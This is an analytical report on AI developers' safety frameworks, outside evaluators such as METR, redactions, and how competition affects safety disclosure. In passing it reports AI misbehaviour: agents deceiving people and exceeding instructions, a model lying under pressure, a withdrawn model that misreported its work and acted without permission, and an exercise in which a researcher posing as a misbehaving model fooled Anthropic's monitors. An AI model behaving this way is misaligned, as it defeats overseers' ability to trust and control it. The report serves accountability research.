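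### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published a trial version of its framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. Zhu found that 30 of the 32 material changes to existing commitments weakened them. For example, OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but the new version leaves outside testing to OpenAI's discretion.

The 2025 version also says that when OpenAI fine-tunes, compresses or distils a model that was below its "high" threshold, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. This makes sense for a smaller copy that is worse at everything, but fine-tuning can make a model better than the original at particular tasks, so the original's low scores may not be good evidence about the new model. OpenAI's twelve-item changelog does not mention this rule.

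How strict a safety framework is can depend on its wording, as a dispute over OpenAI's framework showed in February 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "high" cybersecurity ability, which appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI acknowledged in the model's safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. On that reading, the requirement depends on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for.

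One of Google DeepMind's AI research thresholds used to apply to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development. Progress had to be "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company changed this to a model that "has been used" to make progress substantially faster than "historical rates". The company said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

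Critics have concentrated on the missing "2x". It was only an example, but it showed roughly what "substantially" meant, and the dates showed what to compare it with. The loss of "can" may matter even more. A test showing that a model was able to speed up research would have met the old threshold, but the new one apparently requires the speed-up to have happened, so it gives less warning.

Because Google DeepMind removed the number from its threshold, its October 2026 statement that AI had not significantly sped up its progress is harder to interpret. Readers can't tell whether a speed-up of 1.5 times, or even two times, would have counted as significant. Anthropic's current threshold is hard to measure, but it at least includes the number that Google DeepMind removed.

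Google DeepMind also promises new tests when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but does not define "material". In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, asked about new risk tests, the company first said that its tests of Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said that additional tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. An increase this large seems material on any ordinary reading, although a high score on one reasoning test doesn't prove that a model is more dangerous.

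### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025 (xAI, 2025) set an unusually clear condition for releasing a model, requiring a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

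Six days later, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9%, so xAI's own documents confirm that the model exceeded the threshold. The card did not mention the threshold. xAI suggested that the high rate might partly come from training the model to answer anything that wasn't clearly prohibited. It also said the result raised no serious concerns, because the model was for coding and people were unlikely to use it widely as a general assistant.

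That explanation is weak because the framework made no exception for coding models, and xAI said in the same card that people could use this one as a general chat model. Honesty also matters in coding, since a programmer may rely on the model to report accurately what it changed and whether the tests passed. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control is greater with models that carry out tasks than with those that only chat.

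xAI did have a possible defence. Its framework said that the benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". This might have allowed the release, but xAI did not cite the clause or compare the benefits with the risks. The critical post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* treats the release as a plain violation. That is the most natural reading, though the clause leaves some room for argument.

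The threshold was also very lenient, as the same critic points out. A model could lie on 49% of the questions and pass, and a low score would be weak evidence about whether it might sabotage its developer's work. The threshold was useful mainly because anyone could check a score of 71.9 against a limit of 50.

Grok 4 Fast may also have exceeded the limit. Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives dishonesty rates of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes skipping the reasoning as a normal way to use the model. The August framework did not specify which rate should count when a model has two modes.

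By April 2026, xAI was using a modified version of MASK (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026), so newer scores may not be comparable with older ones. In the framework that took effect on 30 June, xAI (2026) replaced the numerical threshold with "risk acceptance criteria" and an "overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The new framework adds procedures, including a full risk assessment at least once a year, and a category for harmful manipulation. But nobody outside xAI could tell whether a model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9% would pass. xAI published no account of the revision.

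### Fixed thresholds or overall judgement?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's version 3.0, gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He thinks the old thresholds distorted both Anthropic's safety work and its assessment of risk. The company's leaders saw a reasonable probability that its models would reach the next level within two years. Anthropic would then have needed to protect the models from government-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought impossible in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years.

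Declaring that a model had crossed the line could therefore have badly damaged Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. He expects risk reports to be more honest because Anthropic can now describe a high risk without automatically having to stop. He also thinks the old rules may have drawn effort towards a few impressive protections for model weights and away from duller security work.

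Karnofsky also doubts that any single line separates safe models from dangerous ones. Anthropic adopted stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a large trial and much other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When a model crosses a threshold while the evidence is this unclear, it may be too early to persuade anyone else to act.

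But Karnofsky gives an example of a fixed requirement that worked. He believes Anthropic would not have made its biological-weapons filters so hard to beat without something very much like the old policy, because many teams had to cooperate and a public requirement gave them a reason to. He concludes that the best targets are ambitious but achievable, which supports choosing specific requirements more carefully rather than avoiding them.

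In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change but came to see it more favourably. They think it is better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. They also see value in risk reports covering some unreleased models. However, they point out that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger, while a report that admits an unacceptable risk but defends releasing the model would not get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and mostly decides what to redact, as it did before.

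Karnofsky's argument is stronger against automatic pauses than against tests with fixed pass marks. The pressure he describes came from the consequence of a model crossing the threshold. Once Anthropic had removed that consequence, it could more easily have committed to stating in advance which results would count as crossing. The other objection, that good tests soon go out of date, is a reason to update them often. Anthropic could choose the tests a few weeks before it examines each new model and publish them with the results.

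Anthropic's conduct since February gives Karnofsky some support. In August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, and in November it announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. It might have been slower to say either under the old policy, with its automatic pause. But the August report also described the research speed-up as "not yet" a factor of two when Anthropic's private estimate was just below that. The company evidently still had some reason to describe a borderline result favourably.

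Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces Anthropic to write good risk reports. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports and put pressure on the companies with weaker ones. That could work if several companies published them, but in March 2026 Williams and Freund said no other leading developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Until others do, readers can mainly compare each Anthropic report with earlier ones. This is harder when the definitions change between reports, as they did twice for automated research between February and August.

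## How independent are the outside checks?

Outside evaluators see much more of what happens inside AI companies than they did in 2023, and they have publicly disagreed with those companies. But they still need the companies' permission, and the companies still control much of the evidence that evaluators can publish. Most of the detailed checks also come from one nonprofit, METR, and concern one developer, Anthropic, so readers know much less about other developers.

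### Testing, reviewing and working inside

An outsider can test a model, review the developer's written argument, or work inside the company with access to its staff and records.

| Check | Who has done it | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | METR, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, on models from OpenAI or Anthropic | Abilities, bad behaviour and jailbreaks that the developer missed | Abilities that weak elicitation leaves hidden, and how the company itself uses the model |
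| Reviewing an argument | METR, on Anthropic's risk reports and on how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models | Gaps in reasoning and overstated results | Evidence that is wrong or missing |
| Working inside | METR at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Redwood Research at OpenAI | Failures of monitoring, and differences between private and public accounts | Whatever the evaluators don't think to ask about |

The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters shows why the kind of check matters. The filters worked in the ordinary product, so testing it would not have revealed the gap. Neither would reviewing the February 2026 risk report, which did not mention it. An evaluator inside the company could have found the gap, but only after learning that contractors had separate access to the model.

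Reviewers also depend on the developer's honesty. METR said of its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, that it had assumed good faith behind many of the company's answers. It added that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

Outside researchers have run two tests inside AI companies that they could not have run through a public product. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. According to METR, the researcher posed as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not see the researcher's notes, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thought they would find such an attack very difficult. METR's *Updates*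 page describes a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October 2026, in which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses.

### How access has grown

METR began as the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4 before its release. It later described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots, not audits, and said it had lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Evaluators could usually send a model requests and read its answers, much as a customer would, but could not examine its internal workings, and many still can't. They also have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

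For GPT-5 in 2025, METR also had access to the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to METR's assurance checklist, although it could not independently verify those answers.

The largest change came in the second half of 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team has begun to receive this access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

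*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It also says that Anthropic can't block publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

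EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports the view of Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that a good outside check depends on evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give evaluators the same kind of access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the arrangement as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies agreed to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this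 plausible because the Accord commits companies to less than Altman promised.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest check so far is its risk report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which covers the month to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved the private facts that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

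METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue (unauthorised) deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. It also concluded that a large deployment could not have stayed hidden from an active investigation or survived a determined effort to shut it down.

This conclusion draws on several kinds of evidence. Agents could finish some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions, though METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain lasting power. METR gave little weight to standard tests of models' inclinations and relied more on actual incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately. This was sensible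 because models often recognise tests, but outsiders without access to those private reports could not have done the same.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. But METR said the project "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and listed several reasons:

- Any company could have left without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company took part and withdrew.
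- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR may have held unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, because it needs good relations with the companies to do its work. It acknowledged that those relations influenced the project's design and some smaller decisions, including how hard it resisted redactions. It stood by its conclusions and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

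### Who chooses the reviewer, and who can cut the text?

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework requires outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances. It says that Anthropic appoints the reviewers, so Anthropic decides who meets the criteria. The criteria are reasonable. Reviewers should know AI safety research well, have no major conflicts of interest, and see the report with few or no redactions. In its October announcement, Anthropic added that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

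The company's power over what METR publishes has varied from one project to the next.

| METR's work | What the company could do | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withdraw silently, or redact private information about itself | Some redactions, none that METR considered important beyond those it noted |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact | No redactions |
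| Assessment of Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Redact any private information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Later work under the October 2026 terms | Redact only within agreed categories | Not yet known |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October, but an unused veto can still affect a review because the authors know it exists. The November assessment came out three weeks after Anthropic described its redaction rights as narrow, but its terms let Anthropic remove anything private. METR had started the assessment two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next assessment will show how narrow the new categories are in practice.

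Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove information that could help competitors. That is a legitimate concern, and METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that divided the people who saw the evidence, rather than just its accuracy in reporting a clear measurement.

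Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should avoid putting readers in this position by publishing as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions, partly so that outsiders can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Her example is METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems. METR published its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. Readers could not do the same with the November assessment.

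METR's access still benefited the public, who would not otherwise have learned that Anthropic's private August report was less definite than the public one.

METR does not always judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold evidence. In its first review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on private evidence, such as internal tests and the staff survey, but that METR did not examine whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. A developer can therefore withhold a lot from a report without marking any redactions.

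METR has to keep some information secret to get access to unreleased models. Only the researchers directly involved may know details of such a model, which they refer to by a code name (METR, 2026). This lowers the risk of leaks but also means that few colleagues can challenge the researchers' interpretation. Companies have some reason for caution, because attackers stole a METR access key for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

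### Why METR publishes two reviews

Because Anthropic revised its 2025 pilot report during METR's review, readers saw a report that its reviewer had already helped to improve.

METR now reviews the original and corrected versions of a report separately. For Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published one review of the 11 February text and another of a corrected text it received on 3 March. It did the same in May for the section on automated research. METR (2026) recommends reading the first of the two May reviews because it assesses the report as METR originally received it.

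The original text shows what Anthropic considered good enough before anyone objected. If METR reviewed only corrected reports, a company could submit a weak argument, let METR find the faults, and publish the repaired version with a favourable review. The May update also had a practical weakness, because METR based it on changes it expected Anthropic to make, and the final wording might differ. METR promised another review if the final changes materially affected its opinion.

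### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

The harshest criticism of these arrangements came a few days after Amodei's pledge, when Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too close to Anthropic, is too small, and has no authority over it.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. AI companies also give METR free tokens worth a lot of money. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic organisation, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving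 funded the organisation that METR split from, and later a programme at RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits there is no proof.

METR's published policy addresses some threats to its independence. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it confirms that it uses significant amounts of free tokens. Its funders include The Audacious Project, The Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK AI Security Institute. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to depend on any single grant. METR also says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its assessments. The policy does less about friendships, which remain after they are disclosed.

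METR's record doesn't settle how independent it is of Anthropic. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, and that the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold by July. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have published neither statement. But in at least four of its five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR also agreed with the company that the overall risk was low or very low. It could have agreed because the ratings were correct or because it was a little too friendly. A second evaluator with the same access but without METR's ties to the company could help settle the question.

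Gyges is right that METR is small. It has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* gives an insider's account of METR and similar organisations feeling "woefully under-resourced" and struggling even to read and answer all the developers' safety claims. The six-person team at Anthropic was large enough to study one question for eleven weeks and produce useful results, but too small to monitor the whole company, and METR is now taking on work at OpenAI as well.

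The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank can't send them away. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR's staff know this. Gyges calls Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie and says METR is complicit because it didn't correct it. The comparison is certainly misleading, but the accusation against METR seems unfair. METR said years ago that it had not meant to claim it was auditing companies or holding them to account, and its Frontier Risk Report describes the report's own limits.

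### What evaluation reports leave out

METR's recent disclosures are better than was normal a few years ago. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models published between 2023 and 2025, some by developers and some by outside evaluators. It scored each report from 0 to 2 on nine items, including who the evaluators were, what access they had, and how the developer had chosen and paid them. The scores cover only what the reports disclosed.

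The average score was 0.86. Reports usually described what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but scored only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how evaluators were selected and paid. Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, and three mentioned their background.

The low score for selection and payment matters most for the reports by outside evaluators, since many of the others came from developers that had used their own staff. All seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute scored zero on this item. METR's three reports averaged about 0.8 overall, slightly below the average for the whole group. In its November 2026 assessment, however, METR reported its staffing, the number of interviews, the free tokens and the fact that Anthropic had not paid it.

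### Proposals for access levels and audits

Charnock and colleagues suggest three standard levels of access, so that readers can tell what kind of test an evaluator could run. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it. At the middle level, they can see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and get substantial information about it. At the highest level, they can examine the model fully, retrain it, and get comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it.

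More access mainly reduces the risk of missing a dangerous ability. If a model fails a test, an evaluator with the highest level of access can retrain it to see whether the ability appears, whereas one with the lowest can only try different requests. Charnock and colleagues think the lowest level might be enough for a minor update, and the highest might suit a model whose release depends on the results. They treat testing time separately, with options from none before release to more than 20 working days. Deeper access also makes theft and leaks more likely, though they think companies could manage these risks with methods other industries already use.

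*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes full audits, in which independent experts would check a company's claims against its private records and judge its practices against common standards. Three METR employees are among the authors. The paper sets out four levels of assurance. In January 2026 the lowest matched the best existing practice. The second, which requires more private information and less reliance on the company's statements, is the near-term goal for the leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

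METR's work inside Anthropic since then seems closer to the second level than to the first. It lacks most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues want for independence, such as standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. It would work to government-approved standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would partly meet Gyges's objection, because evaluators would answer to someone other than the company they examine.

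Under this proposal, company boards and sometimes regulators would receive the full audit. The public would still not see all of it, but might get a summary or a redacted version. Readers would have to trust the auditor, as they did with METR in November, but someone with power over the company could see the evidence.

Cotra thinks auditing is premature for the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too vague to verify and there are no agreed standards. She would prefer that outsiders investigate open questions and publish what they find. Her objection applies less to safeguards and security. An auditor could check today whether filters run on every route to a model, or how many employees can access its weights. But an auditor could not verify Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden faults, because nobody has agreed on what evidence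 would establish it.

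## Has competition reduced what developers disclose?

Competition has probably reduced disclosure, mainly because companies want to keep information from each other. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November assessment because it thought the material could help competitors. There is weaker evidence for the more common criticism, that haste leads companies to release models before they have finished testing them or writing up the results. Google has published its reports sooner since 2025, and Meta's have become much longer, with no sign that competition has eased. Competition has also weakened companies' promises by making them unwilling to accept rules that their rivals don't follow, though at Anthropic this came with more disclosure.

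### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a late report.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 9 May | Google updates the card, which by now includes results on dangerous abilities |
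| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report |
| 29 August | Fortune reports an open letter from 60 UK lawmakers, and Google replies |

Google promised to publish safety information in 2023, first at the White House and later under a G7 code of conduct, and again in Seoul in 2024. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that critics thought it had broken those promises. Google denied this, and the wording partly supported its denial, since the White House promise had no deadline. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a detailed report would follow once the whole 2.5 series was generally available.

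The public could already use the model, and an attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. In a letter published by the activist group PauseAI, British lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for reports, and to name outside testers and give the dates of their work. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Google's reply that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google had not answered in April when asked whether they had, and the quoted reply still gives no dates or results.

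*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes the late and short card. Kevin Bankston, of the think tank the Center for Democracy and Technology, saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency" and offered two explanations for the card. Google might not have finished testing the model before releasing it. Or it might have finished but adopted a policy of withholding the results until all its users had the model, which wouldn't require any shortage of time.

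Google told Fortune that it had carried out "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. However, the card lists these separately from Google's tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or cyberattacks, so the statement doesn't settle whether Google had finished those more important tests.

Google may not have thought it needed to test Gemini 2.5 fully before releasing it. It sets an "alert threshold" well below each level of ability it considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next round of testing will stay below the dangerous level. In the May model card, it wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. A company that reasons this way can release a model before testing it fully and still follow its own framework.

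When Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, but not the dangerous level. In response, Google planned to test more often and work faster on protections. Its reasoning about Gemini 2.0 had therefore held up, by its own account. But people had been using Gemini 2.5 Pro for at least three weeks before they could read about the alert.

Google had also delayed publishing safety results before 2025. Thomas Woodside, an AI policy specialist, observed that Google had last published results on dangerous abilities in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Dataconomy, 2025). That gap of about four months was longer than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so an intensifying race in 2025 isn't needed to explain the later delay.

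Politics is another possible cause. By spring 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that "pro-growth AI policies" should take priority over safety. Companies may have expected less trouble for being slow to keep promises made to the Biden administration. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown. The political shift and this growing pressure came at about the same time, so the timing of a late report can't show which of them caused it.

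### Missing reports and shorter tests

Other companies had similar lapses that spring. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research weeks after releasing the product. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". It did publish a report on its reasoning models, such as o3, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. The argument has some merit, since a model weaker than one the company has tested will usually be less dangerous. But the reasoning models didn't necessarily beat GPT-4.1 on every benchmark. OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, so the earlier safety results for GPT-4o didn't show that GPT-4.1 was below OpenAI's thresholds.

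Google handled a similar case better in August 2026. In a model card for its Gemini 3.5 audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) relied on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it described as its most generally capable models at the time. Readers could at least see which models it had tested and judge whether the comparison was fair. OpenAI could have written a similar note for GPT-4.1 in an afternoon, so lack of time is a poor explanation for its absence. OpenAI may have been guided by the reason it gave, which concerned which models deserve a report.

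Evidence of shorter testing is more directly relevant to time pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Outside testers had very little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year, but this is weaker evidence because they may have had no longer with earlier Anthropic models. Automated tests also let a team do more in a day than it could in 2023, so a shorter test period is worrying mainly for slow work, such as trials with people or a skilled attacker's search for jailbreaks.

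### Meta and Google in 2026

Meta's newer reports are the best evidence that a company can reverse a decline in disclosure. Meta launched Muse Spark, its first major model after Llama 4, on 8 April 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has more than 150 pages. Meta could not rule out that, without safeguards, the model would give serious help with chemical or biological weapons, so it argued that its safeguards made the release acceptable.

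Meta also published results that made its model, Muse Spark, look worse than its competitors' models. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark, compared with 37.6% against GPT-5.4 and 31.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. On AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out harmful tasks with several steps, Muse Spark complied with 26% of requests, while the other two complied with about 10% and 8%. Meta also reported that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo Research had seen so far. Meta would have had little reason to publish these results if it only wanted to win customers.

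The report was still late, dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) discussed it on launch day, so the April document could be a revision of an earlier release. If it was the first version, the public waited almost as long for it as for Google's six-page card.

| Model | Public release | Date of first report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
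| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | none | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | November 2025 | same month |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | February 2026 | same month |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 28 April 2026 | 20 days |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | May 2026 | same month |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | same month |

Google has published safety documents more promptly since Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on dangerous abilities, came out in the same month as the model. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) also came out in the same month as their models. Each document could still have appeared a few weeks after its model, but any delay was shorter than the wait for the full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

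After Muse Spark, Meta published the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). It also wrote the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* for a version of the original model that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. When Google released a comparable mode, it at first relied on its tests of Gemini 3 Pro, so Meta was more thorough here than one of its main competitors.

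Meta and Google improved their reports while the market stayed competitive, so time pressure evidently doesn't force a company to publish late or thin reports, though it may still have mattered in 2025. Meta had rebuilt much of its AI operation since Llama 4, and both companies had faced public criticism and new laws. Muse Spark was also potentially more dangerous than Llama 4, so Meta had more to explain.

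OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 also shows that companies can still slow down. At the US government's request, the company first gave the model only to "trusted partners", to allow time to assess its abilities. It released the model to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The delay shows that a government can get a developer to wait, but it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would have done without the request.

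The second, more telling case is OpenAI's decision in September to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks, but was less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead without permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the public, including customers and competitors, why the company had given up a stronger product.

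### Keeping information from rivals

Companies' own statements are more direct evidence that they withhold information to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

A company with embarrassing evidence could give the same reason, so the statement doesn't prove that competition was the cause. But METR was still able to publish its main conclusion, that progress had roughly doubled in speed. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to hide bad news, it would have had more reason to suppress that conclusion than the details behind it.

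The motive for disclosing less may not be purely commercial. Anthropic considers very fast AI progress dangerous, so it could believe that helping other developers speed up would increase the risk as well as hurt its business. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters, and the effect on readers is the same either way.

This kind of secrecy is likely to be worst for claims about automated research. Details of which research tasks AI has sped up, and by how much, could be very useful to a competitor, while a biology score is little help in building a better model. The more AI speeds up a company's research, the more valuable this evidence is to competitors and the more reason the company has to withhold it.

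As early as March 2023, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape", along with safety, when it withheld the size and training details of GPT-4. Since then, companies have been least open about such details, although they also have good reason to say little about training data because they fear copyright lawsuits.

Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic may remove trade secrets from a risk report, but if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions are significant, an outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version. Redactions count as significant if a reader of the public version "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree" with the conclusions. The reviewer must then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable and whether they affected any disagreement with Anthropic. The rule is sensible because it requires more outside scrutiny when the public sees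 less. Its weakness is that Anthropic's own leaders and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant.

Anthropic has also disclosed information that it had reason to keep secret. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the company discussed its unreleased Model 2 in August 2026. This discussion revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a better model than its public ones. In 2025, Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of its pilot risk report with METR before its framework required any such report.

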